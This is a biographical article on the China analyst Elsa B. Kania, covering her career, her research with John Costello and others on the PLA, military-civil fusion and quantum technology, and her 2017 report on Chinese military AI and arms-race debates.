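# Elsa B. Kania: career and work on Chinese military AI

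## Education, study in Beijing and professional posts

Elsa B. Kania is an American political scientist who studies the Chinese military, mostly by reading what its officers, academies and newspapers publish in Chinese. Her best-known work is a 2017 report on how China's armed forces think about artificial intelligence. She has since written about their cyber units, their dealings with civilian technology firms and how their commanders make decisions. In May 2020, while she was still a doctoral student, The Wire China, a magazine on Chinese business and politics, counted her among the most prominent voices on US-China relations. Her work is in demand because the Chinese military writes a great deal about its plans, but little of it in English, and officials in Washington or Canberra who cannot read Chinese depend on specialists to interpret it.

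China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), include the navy, air force and missile force as well as the ground troops, and answer to the Chinese Communist Party. Christian Wirth (2025), in *The Transformation of the Chinese People’s Liberation Army into a ‘World-class Military’*, finds that the demand for loyalty to the Party dominates defence policy and pervades the organisation's culture. Kania's main affiliation since 2017 has been the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank on defence and security policy.

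Kania uses open-source analysis, or research from publicly available material, as a note under her name states in *Command Confrontation* (Kania, 2025), a paper on Chinese military command for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies. The sources in her footnotes include articles from the military's newspaper, *PLA Daily*; a 2013 textbook on information operations; an article from the journal *China Military Science*; and a government white paper. She sometimes identifies a writer's employer. For example, she notes that one *PLA Daily* commentator belongs to the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, which gives his article more weight than an outside enthusiast's, though it is still not an order. The weakness of the method is that officers who write about future war often describe what they hope for. When James Minnich interviewed her for a US defence institute in Honolulu in *China's Military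 Bet on the Future* (Minnich, 2025), Kania acknowledged the hype but also saw real progress, with the balance varying by technology.

Two PLA terms recur throughout Kania's writing. Her Harvard dissertation, *China's Command Revolution*, defines informatization (信息化) as an agenda of using information technology as a core enabler of military power. In practice, that has meant fibre-optic networks, satellites and data links through which ships, aircraft and headquarters share information. Intelligentization (智能化) is the PLA's term for the next stage, in which AI becomes central to military power. Its near-term uses are more modest than the term suggests. Kania's example to Minnich was software that processes huge quantities of intelligence data to shorten the time between finding a target and firing at it.

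### Harvard and Beijing

Kania graduated from Harvard College in 2016. She graduated summa cum laude and was a member of Phi Beta Kappa, according to *Elsa B. Kania*, her biography on the website of the think tank CNAS. Her senior thesis, "China's Cyber Strategy in Times of 'Cyber Anarchy'", won the $2,400 James Gordon Bennett Prize, and she is the only recipient listed for that prize in the Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences' *2015–2016 Student Prize Recipients* (2026). The thesis examined how the PLA's strategic thinking on information and cyber warfare had changed. Her later work has stayed close to that question, though much of it concerns AI instead of cyber weapons. Her graduate degrees are in government, and she came to military AI from the study of information warfare, not from computing.

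Before she graduated, Kania also went to Beijing as a Boren Scholar. David L. Boren Scholarships fund American undergraduates' overseas study of languages and cultures that the US government considers critical to national security. The Pentagon's Defense Language and National Security Education Office offers up to $25,000 for up to one academic year. In return, students promise to work for the federal government for at least a year in a job related to national security.

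DLNSEO also sets the order in which award holders must look for that job. Anyone who won the award in 2008 or later must first try the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State and the intelligence agencies. If none of them has a position, the award holder can take any federal post with national security responsibilities, and the office defines national security broadly enough to include water security and international finance. As a last resort, the office may accept a job in education related to the student's subject, case by case.

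CNAS and the other institutes that publish her biography don't give the year or length of her Boren Scholarship stay in Beijing, the school where she took classes, or the job that counted towards her year of service. The stay must have come before she graduated in 2016, because under the rules graduate students apply for a separate award, the Boren Fellowship.

She also interned in Beijing at the Carnegie-Tsinghua Center for Global Policy, a research centre that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace ran with Tsinghua University. Some of her biographies call her a "young ambassador" there. Carnegie China's *The Young Ambassadors Program* shows that this was the centre's name for its interns, who supported its Chinese and foreign scholars and helped with its events. The internship does not show that she studied at Tsinghua.

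Descriptions of her Mandarin have grown more modest over the years. An early biography hosted by the publisher GovExec describes her as "fluent". *Elsa Kania*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where she later worked, credits her with "professional proficiency", and CNAS now uses "working proficiency". All three are compatible with her work, which involves reading Chinese military textbooks.

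Kania returned to Harvard for graduate study in the Department of Government, where she earned a master's degree, which CNAS does not date, and then a doctorate. GovExec's biography, from her first years at CNAS, does not mention graduate school, so she probably started after 2017. By May 2020 she was dividing her time between Cambridge and Washington. CNAS dates the PhD to the autumn of 2025, and Harvard's online repository holds the dissertation. *Elsa Kania*, a short biography published by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in April 2023, describes her as working on military learning and innovation "in comparative perspective", but her plan changed, and the finished dissertation is about command in the PLA.

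### First jobs and the move to CNAS

Her first jobs were junior ones in business, government and universities. Most of her biographies list only the employers, but the Women's Media Center, a US organisation that helps journalists find women experts, also gives her positions. It lists her as an intern at FireEye, a cybersecurity company, a summer analyst for the Department of Defense, and an analyst with the Long Term Strategy Group, a defence consultancy. She was also a research assistant at two Harvard institutes that study international affairs, the Belfer Center and the Weatherhead Center. None of these jobs has a public date. *Elsa B. Kania*, a January 2018 author page on the military strategy website The Strategy Bridge, already describes her work for FireEye, the Department of Defense, the consultancy and the Beijing centre in the past tense. She had left college less than two years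 earlier, so some of these were presumably student jobs.

Kania then worked freelance while serving as an adjunct fellow at CNAS. GovExec's biography also lists her as an independent analyst and consultant, a consulting analyst with the firm Pointe Bello, and a policy adviser to the non-profit Technology for Global Security. She and the analyst John Costello had also founded a small research institute on Chinese cyber and intelligence operations.

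An adjunct fellow is a researcher affiliated with an institute but not on its full-time staff. CNAS does not give the date she joined, but it published her report on the PLA and AI on 28 November 2017. She contributed to its Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Initiative and to a programme on the security of 5G mobile networks, and she was on the research team for its Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and National Security. She later became an adjunct senior fellow. The Wire China still called her an adjunct fellow in May 2020, while the China scholar Andrew Erickson (2021) called her an adjunct senior fellow in *The Elsa Kania Bookshelf* in June 2021.

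### Fellowships and visiting posts

Most of the other names on her curriculum vitae are attachments of the same sort, several of them at once.

Some of Kania's posts were with policy institutes. In 2018 she was a Fulbright Specialist at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute in Canberra, under a US government programme that sends experts abroad for short projects. She was also a non-resident fellow of that institute's International Cyber Policy Centre. She was a research fellow at CSET, which works on the security side of new technologies and now lists her among its alumni. She was a non-resident fellow for the defence of the Indo-Pacific at the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank that analyses armed conflicts. The Institute for Security and Technology lists her as a policy adviser in *Elsa B. Kania*.

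Some of her other posts were with the US armed forces. She was an associate of the China Aerospace Studies Institute, the Air Force's centre for research on China. The Army's Training and Doctrine Command named her an official "Mad Scientist", a title for outsiders who help it think about future warfare. She was also a visiting scholar at the Daniel K. Inouye Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies in Honolulu, the Defense Department institute where Minnich interviewed her. The Penn Project on the Future of U.S.-China Relations' *Current Fellows* also lists her as an officer in the U.S. Navy Reserve, a post that CNAS's biography doesn't mention.

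She has also held visiting posts in Asia, in the Military Transformations Programme of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore and at the Taiwan Center for Security Studies. CNAS gives no dates for any of these posts, but older biographies help narrow them down. In April 2023 she was affiliated with the Australian institute, the Institute for the Study of War and the Air Force centre, and CNAS now lists all three as previous positions. The biographies of 2021 and 2023 don't include the posts in Singapore, Taiwan and Honolulu, which suggests that she took them up later.

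The dozen positions on this list are closer to arrangements for writing, giving talks and meeting other specialists than to jobs. For example, Kania was in the third group of fellows at the Penn Project on the Future of U.S.-China Relations, a University of Pennsylvania programme, which ran from April to December 2025. Each fellow wrote one policy paper, discussed a draft on campus in May, could join a trip to China in June, and briefed policymakers in Washington in September. The Penn Project's programme for the Washington event, *Third Cohort* (2025), lists Kania as presenting a paper on how US security cooperation with Taiwan affects China's calculations and the prospects for deterrence.

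The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point, chose Kania as one of sixteen research fellows for 2026. The institute's *2026 Call for Fellows* describes the positions as unpaid and non-resident, with a term from 15 January to 31 December. Fellows must submit a short article by July and a draft of a long one by October. They also attend a symposium at West Point in March and a conference in November, join five online calls between February and October, and review one submission to the institute's journal. They must include the fellowship title in their biographies.

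The other hosts do not publish what they asked of her or whether they paid. Funding can also reach an outside author's work through the institute that commissions it. Microsoft, for example, financed the Hague centre's research project on NATO's digital capabilities, to which *Command Confrontation* was a guest contribution. CNAS includes the usual disclaimer that her views are her own and not those of the institutions. Still, a good part of her career has involved bodies that belong to the US military, the force that the PLA measures itself against, and many of the people she writes for are planning for a possible war with China. This need not bias her conclusions, and other readers of Chinese can check them because she cites public documents.

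### Testimony before Congress and its commissions

On 23 February 2017, according to the Women's Media Center, Kania testified on China's advanced weapons before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to report to it on the security implications of trade with China. She had left college the year before and was not yet well known. Her CNAS report came out nine months later.

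On 19 July 2018, Kania testified before the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, about China's threat to American leadership in research and innovation, in both government laboratories and private companies. In 2019 she testified again before the U.S.-China commission, at a hearing on technology, trade and military-civil fusion, China's policy of linking its civilian and defence economies so that each can use the other's technology. Helen Toner and Jeff Ding, whom CSET lists alongside her, also testified on competition in AI.

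In a biography filed in April 2023, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wrote that Kania had appeared before it twice. It had probably invited her a third time, since a commission has little reason to write a biography of a past witness. CNAS and several other hosts also mention an invitation to testify before the National Commission on Service, a temporary panel that Congress created to study military and public service, but none of them gives a date.

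### Current position and the book

CNAS lists Kania as an adjunct senior fellow in its Technology and National Security Program, and her West Point fellowship runs until the end of December 2026. Neither position is full-time, and CNAS does not name a full-time employer. There is no public record of what else she does for a living.

Unlike CNAS, the Women's Media Center directory lists her as a visiting scholar in Honolulu and "previously" an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS. The directory entry appears to be older, since it describes her as a doctoral candidate with a dissertation still to write, whereas CNAS lists Honolulu among her past posts and gives a date for her PhD. A later notice from Columbia University's China and the World Program, *CWP alum on Penn Project on the Future of U.S.-China Relations lecture* (2026), also places her at CNAS in announcing an online talk on diplomacy and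 deterrence in March 2026.

Kania's book, *Fighting to Innovate*, appears to be unpublished. Erickson expected it from the Naval Institute Press in 2022, and by April 2023 the U.S.-China commission expected it that year. The Women's Media Center gives the full title as *Fighting to Innovate: National Security and Technology in China's New Era* and calls her its author, as though it were on sale. But a search for the title turns up no publisher's page or library record, and CNAS, which lists her journals and newspapers individually, doesn't mention the book. Neither Kania nor the publisher has said publicly whether she has dropped it or is still writing it.

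## Joint research with John Costello and other co-authors

Kania co-wrote much of her work. She wrote for the website Defense One with Samuel Bendett on technology ties between China and Russia, with Wilson VornDick on the PLA's interest in gene editing, and with Andrew Imbrie on why great powers should talk to each other about AI. Erickson also lists a chapter with Peter Wood on how the PLA moved from copying foreign weapons towards designing its own, and a study with Ian Burns McCaslin of the military's part in China's response to Covid-19, which they treated as a peacetime test of wartime mobilisation. Her longest partnership was with John Costello, with whom she published at least four pieces between 2017 and 2021 on the PLA's information forces and on quantum technology.

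### Costello and the institute

As an enlisted Navy sailor, Costello was an analyst and operations officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. He specialised there in the cyber, electronic and information warfare of foreign adversaries, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS, 2023). He then researched Chinese cyber espionage for a contractor, Defense Group Inc. As a fellow on the staff of a House committee, he helped investigate the 2015 breach of the government's personnel agency, according to New America's *John Costello*.

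Costello later held more senior posts. The Org's *John Costello* lists him at the Department of Homeland Security's cyber agency. At the Department of Commerce he was a deputy assistant secretary and set up its intelligence analysis. He was also deputy executive director of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which advised Congress on cyber strategy. In July 2021 he moved to the new cyber office at the White House, as MeriTalk's *Costello Named Chief of Staff at Office of the National Cyber Director* reported. He joined CSIS in June 2023 as deputy director of its AI centre, but CSIS now lists him as a non-resident associate. He is now a principal at WestExec Advisors, a consultancy. WestExec Advisors' *John Costello* also lists him as an adjunct fellow in the CNAS programme to which Kania belongs.

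The China Cyber and Intelligence Studies Institute was a non-profit meant to brief policymakers from Chinese-language sources. Costello was still setting it up when he first testified before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2016. Accounts of who founded it differ. Kania's early biographies count her as a founder, while the notice in Costello and McReynolds (2018), *China's Strategic Support Force*, names only Costello and Joe McReynolds, another analyst of Chinese information warfare. By then Costello was "Director Emeritus". In a February 2021 article, McReynolds's biography still listed the institute, but Kania's did not. The institute seems to have lapsed as its founders took other jobs, though there is no public notice of its closing.

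### The Strategic Support Force

Until the end of 2015, the PLA's space, cyber and electronic warfare units belonged to separate parts of its general departments, powerful headquarters that army officers dominated. Xi Jinping's military reforms moved them into a new Strategic Support Force. Its Space Systems Department launched and tracked satellites, while its Network Systems Department took in the units for cyber espionage, network attack and jamming. The force also acquired a base that conducts psychological warfare against Taiwan and, a little later, the units that run the military's communications networks.

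Kania and Costello gave their fullest account of the PLA's Strategic Support Force in "Seizing the Commanding Heights", published in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* in 2021. The title echoes Chinese military writing. In testimony to the U.S.-China commission, Costello quoted a PLA text on contesting "new military strategic commanding heights", among them space and cyberspace. A missile aimed at a distant ship, for example, needs a satellite to find the ship, a network to pass on its position and a navigation signal to steer by. A single force that ran all of these, and could also blind or jam an opponent's, might use them more effectively than separate units could. Kania and Costello therefore expected the force to be integral to any future Chinese war, and thought it might also become a source of military innovation.

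Kania and Costello had to infer the new force's structure from scattered sources, including military newspapers, technical papers, procurement notices, social media posts and the five-digit cover numbers that PLA units use in public. When a Chinese news site reported that the head of the PLA's satellite reconnaissance bureau now led "a certain bureau" in the new force, they took this as a good sign that his old bureau had moved with him. A list of postgraduate entrance exams placed one research institute under the Network Systems Department. For another institute, they cited a primary school's report on its spring sports day. Such inferences can be wrong. Kania and Costello noted that analysts first took a unit called the Information Assurance Base for China's counterpart to U.S. Cyber Command, but later evidence showed that it mostly kept the military's own communications running.

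On 19 April 2024 the PLA abolished the Strategic Support Force and replaced it with an Aerospace Force, a Cyberspace Force and an Information Support Force, which runs the networks. All three answer directly to the Central Military Commission, the body through which Xi commands the armed forces. Singer and Bruzzese (2024), in *Farewell to China’s Strategic Support Force. Let’s Meet its Replacements*, found the decision surprising because the old force "seemed to just be coming into its own".

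Costello's explanation, in the Jamestown Foundation's *Planned Obsolescence*, was that the expected synergies between the space and cyber troops had "failed to materialize". He and Kania had been among those who expected them, but he cited their 2021 article only for a detail about unit numbers. His main evidence was the grades of the force's departments, which limit which organisations can direct others. The staff department, supposedly in charge of operations, had the same grade as the two departments beneath it. The force also does not seem to have set up bases where space and cyber troops would work side by side. The PLA could have fixed this in a second round of reforms in 2017 but did not. Costello concluded that the Central Military Commission had probably always wanted a "holding company" to keep the units until each could operate on its own. He added that scandal may have hastened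 the force's end. In 2023 its commander and its former chief of staff, who had become defence minister, reportedly came under investigation for corruption.

The grades are good evidence that the force never operated as a single organization. They are much weaker evidence that anyone planned it that way, since a bungled merger would have produced the same grades. Wuthnow (2024), in *China's New Info Warriors*, takes the less flattering view that Xi was "forced to undo part of his own creation". Either way, the 2021 article is more reliable as an inventory of units than as a forecast. Costello expected the successors to keep most of the old units and missions, so identifying them was still useful. Costello and McReynolds had already raised doubts about integration in 2018, when they asked how the force would combine cyber espionage with cyber attack, which the PLA had always kept separate.

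### Quantum technology

Costello testified on Chinese quantum research in 2017, and he and Kania wrote the CNAS report *Quantum Hegemony?* in 2018. They thought quantum technology could "offset" an American advantage, since US forces rely heavily on secure networks, satellites and stealth.

China was furthest ahead in quantum communications. In quantum key distribution, two parties share an encryption key by sending it as single particles of light. Anyone who intercepts the particles disturbs them, so the two parties notice. China launched the first quantum satellite in August 2016 and was moving sensitive traffic onto quantum networks. Kania and Costello thought this might frustrate American eavesdropping, though the systems would probably remain open to attack. They called China a latecomer to quantum computing that could catch up in the long term. The military worry is that a large enough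 quantum computer could break the encryption now in common use. Their section on quantum sensing relied largely on Chinese researchers' claims about radar, navigation and imaging that might one day expose stealth aircraft or submarines.

Kania and Costello wanted the U.S. government to fund quantum research steadily and to attract and keep scientists. They also said it should start working out the cost and timing of a move to encryption that a quantum computer can't break. They recommended that the Pentagon study whether quantum communications were worth having and test quantum sensors as they matured.

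Seven years later, Federici (2025) returned to the subject in *Vying for Quantum Supremacy*, a staff report for the U.S.-China commission. He confirms China's lead in quantum communications, with a network of more than 10,000 kilometres that reaches 80 cities, but identifies the relay stations as its weak point. Each of the 32 relays on the Beijing–Shanghai line decrypts the key and encrypts it again, so an intruder at a relay can obtain the key without intercepting the light signal. Kania and Costello were right to be cautious. The NSA now advises against quantum key distribution for national security systems, which suggests that the American lag in this field matters less than it seemed to in 2018. Kania and Costello's advice on encryption was also sound, and the US standards institute issued its first quantum-resistant standards in August 2024.

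If anything, Kania and Costello underestimated how fast China would advance in quantum computing, since what they called "the long term" turned out to be well under a decade. Federici puts China near parity with the United States in superconducting machines, one of the main designs, and ahead in a narrow kind of quantum computing that uses light. He warns, though, that most of the Chinese results have not been independently replicated and that the machines depend heavily on imported parts.

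### Military-civil fusion

By 2020 military-civil fusion had become one of the Trump administration's main arguments for restricting technology ties with China. The U.S. State Department's *What is Military-Civil Fusion (MCF)?* described a drive to achieve military dominance by removing the barriers between civilian research and the defence industry and by acquiring foreign technology, "including through theft". If those barriers really had gone, any Chinese laboratory or company might be working for the PLA, and broad restrictions would make sense.

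Kania and Lorand Laskai, then a law student at Yale, disputed that premise in CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China’s Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021). The first of four beliefs they challenged was that Xi had invented the policy. Chinese leaders had pursued some version of it since the early 1980s, with poor results, because state-owned arms firms guarded their monopolies. Kania and Laskai took Xi's urgency as a sign of weakness.

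They were also unconvinced that military-civil fusion gave China a decisive advantage. They counted more than 35 investment funds for it, with expected capital of over $68.5 billion, but officials often announce the amount they hope to raise rather than the amount raised, and some of the money may flow back to the state arms firms. Chinese experts considered the United States the best at fusion and were studying how it did it.

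The third belief was that Chinese law obliges companies to share technology with the military, as Vice President Mike Pence and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo had claimed. Kania and Laskai found no such law. The investor Peter Thiel had pointed to a change in China's constitution, but he appeared to mean the Communist Party's own charter, which binds only Party members and merely lists fusion among its strategies. A draft law on fusion had made little progress since 2018. Kania and Laskai granted that the Party needs no law to make a company hand something over, but they argued that coercion works badly for building weapons with thousands of suppliers. Companies also find ways to stall, as the ride-hailing firm Didi did when regulators asked for user data and it gave them paper printouts.

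Kania and Laskai disputed the idea that nearly every Chinese enterprise takes part, citing Chinese experts' estimate that 2 per cent of private high-tech firms did defence work in 2019, up from less than 1 per cent in 2010. This is the weakest of the four corrections, because a count of firms doesn't measure how much the participating ones matter. They themselves mentioned a joint laboratory between Baidu and a state defence group that reportedly worked on AI for command. They also found that several hundred universities took military money, taught military students or did defence research. That number would matter more than the 2 per cent to American universities worried about their Chinese partners.

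Kania and Laskai argued that US policy conflated military-civil fusion with technology theft, which they saw as a separate problem needing separate remedies. In May 2020, President Trump barred Chinese students and researchers with ties to fusion, and his proclamation defined fusion as the acquisition and diversion of foreign technology. *A Sharper Approach to China’s Military-Civil Fusion Strategy…*, which Defense One published in 2021, proposed prosecuting theft, tightening research security and influencing companies' motives. A Chinese firm with open ownership and no military ties might get quicker permission to invest in the United States, while one with "red flags" would face closer checks. This depends on Washington being able to tell such firms apart, which is hard when a firm has strong reasons to hide its military work.

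Emily Weinstein of CSET was more pessimistic in *Foreign Policy*. CSET's *Don’t Underestimate China’s Military-Civil Fusion Efforts* reproduces the opening of her article, in which she cites a Reuters report that the genomics company BGI was working with the Chinese military, and a former CIA official's remark that Chinese firms help the security services whenever asked. She argued that if this was an incomplete strategy, a successful one "could be catastrophic".

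Kania and Laskai agree with Weinstein on most of the facts, but they judge the risk by how often the Chinese state draws on civilian firms, while Weinstein judges it by what the state could take if it wanted to. Weinstein's standard seems better for sensitive components, because a single diversion may do the damage. Kania and Laskai have the stronger case on a rule that covers thousands of students, where frequency matters a great deal.

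Developments since then have somewhat favoured Weinstein's view. In *Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Military*, Bresnick and McFaul (2025) describe civilian innovation flowing rapidly into the PLA, so the 2021 description of fusion as in its "early stages" is now out of date. Kania's own emphasis had shifted by then. In *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, her testimony to the U.S.-China commission on 13 April 2023, she urged Americans to recognise fusion as a "consequential component" of Beijing's plan to overtake the United States.

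### The China Initiative

Kania and McReynolds made a similar argument about the courts. The Justice Department had launched its China Initiative in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage, and in January 2021 it charged Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, with hiding work for the Chinese government. In *The Biden Administration Should Review and Rebuild the Trump Administration’s China Initiative*, Kania and McReynolds (2021) called the core mission "both justified and necessary" and praised the charges against state hackers who had targeted Covid-19 research. They objected to prosecutors' shift from theft to paperwork violations. Academics had often received poor guidance on declaring foreign funding, and until recently the government had hardly enforced the rules, so many scientists with nothing to hide had broken them. Prosecutors could choose whom to charge, and the programme's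 focus on China in its name made Chinese American scientists fear being singled out.

Kania and McReynolds wanted an independent review of past cases, with apologies where the government had wronged people, and new safeguards against racial bias. They proposed a one-time amnesty for scientists who had innocently failed to declare foreign money, which would also show the government how much had gone undeclared. They also wanted to rename the programme and widen it to cover any state, though they expected most cases would still involve China.

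Defenders of the China Initiative thought the scale of the threat justified a dedicated effort. FBI director Christopher Wray, quoted in The China Story's *The U.S. China Initiative*, put the rate of new China-related counterintelligence cases at nearly one every ten hours. The American Conservative's *The China Initiative Wasn’t Racist* argues that it was "fairly successful" and cites Attorney General Jeff Sessions's point that the Justice Department had charged nobody with spying for China from 2013 to 2016. These are reasons to pursue espionage hard, but they don't address the objection to charging people over undeclared grants.

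The department dropped the case against Chen in January 2022. This also counts slightly against Kania and McReynolds, who had called pursuing such cases legitimate and criticised only how they were handled. On 23 February 2022, a year and a day after their article, the department ended the initiative. Yeh reports in *DOJ scraps the China Initiative* that, by *MIT Technology Review*'s count, nearly 90 per cent of those charged were of Chinese heritage. The department planned to widen its strategy against espionage to cover other countries, much as Kania and McReynolds had suggested, though civil rights groups had been asking for this since before their article appeared.

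## Her analysis of Chinese military AI and the arms race

In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), her best-known report, Kania argued that the PLA expected AI to change the character of war. The report drew on her February 2017 testimony, which covered unmanned systems, and on several essays on military AI that she published that year. She wrote it without a co-author but credited conversations with Costello for one of its main ideas, that the PLA was moving on from exploiting American weaknesses to competing in innovation.

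### From informatized to intelligentized war

The report has more than 300 endnotes, which cite Chinese government plans, articles by officers and academics, technical papers, patents and company announcements. Kania also talked to PLA academics, including some from the National Defense University, which educates officers. She gathered that instructors there were familiar with the idea of intelligentization and that some had begun to include it in their teaching.

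Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, the most senior officer Kania quotes on the subject, directed the Central Military Commission's science and technology body. He predicted a "profound military revolution" in how units fight and what they fight with. Liu had reasons to promote new technology, since his office steered defence research, but Kania found similar expectations elsewhere. The PLA's Joint Staff Department wanted AI in its command system, and China's national AI plan of July 2017 listed support for command decisions among the intended uses of AI.

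Much of the PLA's excitement about AI came from the March 2016 victory of AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, over the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol. The PLA held high-level seminars on the result, and some officers likened the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander. The comparison is flawed because Go players can see the whole board, while a commander can never see the whole battlefield. AlphaGo could also practise against itself, whereas PLA researchers acknowledged that they lacked the data to train a machine for operational command.

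PLA writers also feared another "generational gap" with the United States, because their forces had been slow to adopt information technology. They closely followed the Pentagon's Third Offset, a strategy for regaining a military edge through AI and robotics.

Kania thought China might overtake the United States because it had government money, military-civil fusion and a great deal of data. In June 2017, she wrote in *数字化 – 网络化 – 智能化* ("digitalization, networkization, intelligentization"), published by The Strategy Bridge, that Chinese internet companies' datasets would give them an "inherent advantage". By November she had added that artificially generated data might reduce this advantage, and that the PLA might struggle to collect the data that military systems need.

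### The military uses she expected

Kania discussed the PLA's projects roughly in order of how soon they seemed likely to produce something usable, beginning with unmanned vehicles. In November 2016 the state electronics group CETC flew a swarm of 67 small drones that coordinated with one another, and in June 2017 it flew a swarm of 119. Swarms are cheap compared with the defences needed to stop them, and Kania thought the PLA might use them against American aircraft carriers. She also described a robotic boat, the *Jinghai*, that sailed around the disputed Paracel and Spratly Islands in 2013.

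Her evidence for these weapons varies in quality. The drones had flown and the boat had sailed, but the swarm attack on a carrier was depicted in an exhibit at China's Military Museum, and the footage of a swarm destroying a missile launcher was computer-generated. She said she could not verify a missile designer's claims about cruise missiles with "a very high level" of AI.

Informatization had given commanders more sensor data than they could absorb. Machine learning could also help with this problem by combining the feeds or searching satellite images. In information warfare, it could detect intruders on a network or learn how an enemy's radar behaves and quickly devise a way to counter it. Kania found patents and research projects for several of these uses. These are firmer evidence than an officer's essay, though a patent does not show that anyone has built the device.

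War-gaming appealed to the PLA because its officers lacked combat experience. In September 2017 an AI system called CASIA-Prophet beat human teams 7–1 in a competition at the National Defense University. PLA researchers hoped to build a computer opponent that would make exercises harder and less predictable.

The PLA wanted command software that could suggest and compare plans. Liu Zhong's team at the National University of Defense Technology had worked on command systems since 2006, and by December 2015 some units reportedly had a new one to try out. The Chinese press called his work an "external brain" for commanders. Kania could not tell how much AI the system contained.

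She thought that the PLA's interest in AI for command and war-gaming set it apart from the US military, which seemed to concentrate on immediate, tactical uses. The Pentagon's Project Maven, for example, used AI to analyse drone video. But she was comparing what Chinese researchers were studying with what the Pentagon was about to deploy, which makes the contrast look sharper than it is. American researchers had worked on AI for commanders in the mid-2000s, in a project called Deep Green, which PLA researchers were studying closely.

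### Limits and recommendations

Kania found a general push for innovation in the PLA and many separate AI projects, but no formal AI strategy and no settled theory of how to fight with AI. She expected technical officers and commanders to disagree. Her sources would not include secret research. She called the analysis "somewhat speculative" and offered it as a baseline for later research, ending with a list of open questions, including how soon Chinese systems would be reliable enough to use in a war.

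The report covered only narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks. It predates the large language models that have since changed what a commander's software might do, so its account of the technology is now more dated than its account of the PLA's motives.

She recommended that the US government study the PLA's projects and hold war games between militaries with different command cultures. She wanted more money for basic research when the Trump administration was proposing to cut the National Science Foundation's funding for intelligent systems by 10 per cent. She also wanted scholarships and short stints in government for AI specialists from industry.

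On technology transfer, she supported closer review of Chinese investment but doubted that the United States could stop the flow of knowledge and people. She thought machine learning chips were one of the few things the country might usefully restrict. The US government imposed broad controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China five years later, in October 2022.

### The battlefield singularity

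The report's title comes from an article by Chen Hanghui of the PLA's Nanjing Army Command College. The military's news website published it on 18 March 2016, three days after AlphaGo's match with Lee ended. In Kania's account, Chen expected AI to speed up combat until human minds could no longer keep pace, a point she calls a battlefield "singularity" (奇点). Commanders would then move from being "in the loop", where they take part in each decision, to being "on the loop", where they supervise and keep the final authority. Machines would do most of the fighting, while people planned, administered and commanded.

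Kania inferred from this and other evidence that the PLA might be readier than the US military to take humans "out of the loop" altogether. Chen's article supports a weaker claim, that a PLA academic could openly discuss handing most combat decisions to machines. Kania attributes the idea of the singularity to "certain PLA thinkers", but she cites only Chen for it in her endnotes. She cites a second article, from *China Military Science*, for the broader point that faster combat may mean relying more on AI. Even Chen, as she describes him, leaves humans in charge as supervisors, so they would keep some control over the machines.

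The comparison with the United States is also uneven. Kania quotes Ashton Carter, a former defence secretary, who had said the American military would "never" pursue true autonomy. The article by Chen, an academic at a command college, carries far less authority. General Liu, who was much more senior than Chen, considered a mixture of human and machine intelligence the highest form of future intelligence.

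Kania had other reasons for her inference. PLA writers had discussed the ethics and law of autonomous weapons very little, and the PLA tended to treat international law as something to exploit. Its commanders also distrusted their subordinates, so they might prefer machines. But she recognized that officers who dislike delegating to people may not want to delegate to software either. She thought full autonomy was unlikely in the near future and that the PLA probably had no consensus on it. The executive summary reduces these important qualifications to a clause about human-machine collaboration and "controllability".

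A later survey of the PLA's debate gives her inference little support. In *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト* (2020), a Japanese paper on how the PLA sees AI's military impact, Masafumi Iida (飯田) reports that PLA writers expected humans and machines to make decisions together, each making up for the other's weaknesses. They expected unmanned weapons to dominate the front while people moved to the rear to set strategy and direct campaigns. This resembles Chen's division of labour, with people still in command.

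Kania continued this work in her 2019 testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission and in "'AI Weapons' in Chinese Military Innovation", which the Brookings Institution published in April 2020. The PLA itself uses the term "AI weapon". Its official dictionary, which she had quoted in 2017, defines one as a weapon that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically, but doesn't specify whether a person must approve the attack. In the Brookings paper, she warned that the PLA might deploy unsafe or untested weapons in its hurry to gain an advantage.

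### Why she rejected the term "arms race"

Kania's own language about an AI arms race changed. In March 2017 she published an essay in *The National Interest* titled "The Next U.S.-China Arms Race: Artificial Intelligence?", and in that November's report she warned of "destabilizing arms race dynamics". By April 2018 she called the concept "too simplistic" in Defense One's *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* (2018). In January 2020 *The Diplomat* ran an interview with her, Gady's *Elsa B. Kania on Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition* (2020), under a subheading about the "fallacy" of an AI arms race.

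She objected that AI is neither a weapon nor a single technology. Militaries also want it for maintenance and logistics, and its largest effects may be on jobs and economic growth. Unlike rivals in a missile race, American and Chinese researchers and companies were working together on AI.

For the same reason, she thought traditional arms control would probably fail. By 13 April 2018, 26 states had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but Kania doubted that states could agree on what to ban or check that others were complying. Much of the technology was already on sale, and the Islamic State was using cheap commercial drones to gather intelligence and attack from the air.

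She still thought the military competition was dangerous. If each side automates its weapons and command systems to decide faster than the other, a crisis may escalate before anyone can stop it. The systems could fail in ways no human would, or an enemy could deceive them. Two militaries' algorithms might also react to each other in ways neither side had foreseen.

Kania looked for steps that rivals might take out of self-interest, such as committing to testing standards and to "circuit breakers" that shut down a malfunctioning system. Her precedent was the permissive action link, a device that prevents the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The United States developed it during the Cold War and later shared the technology openly. In a 2019 paper for CSET, she and Andrew Imbrie argued for talks and shared safety practices.

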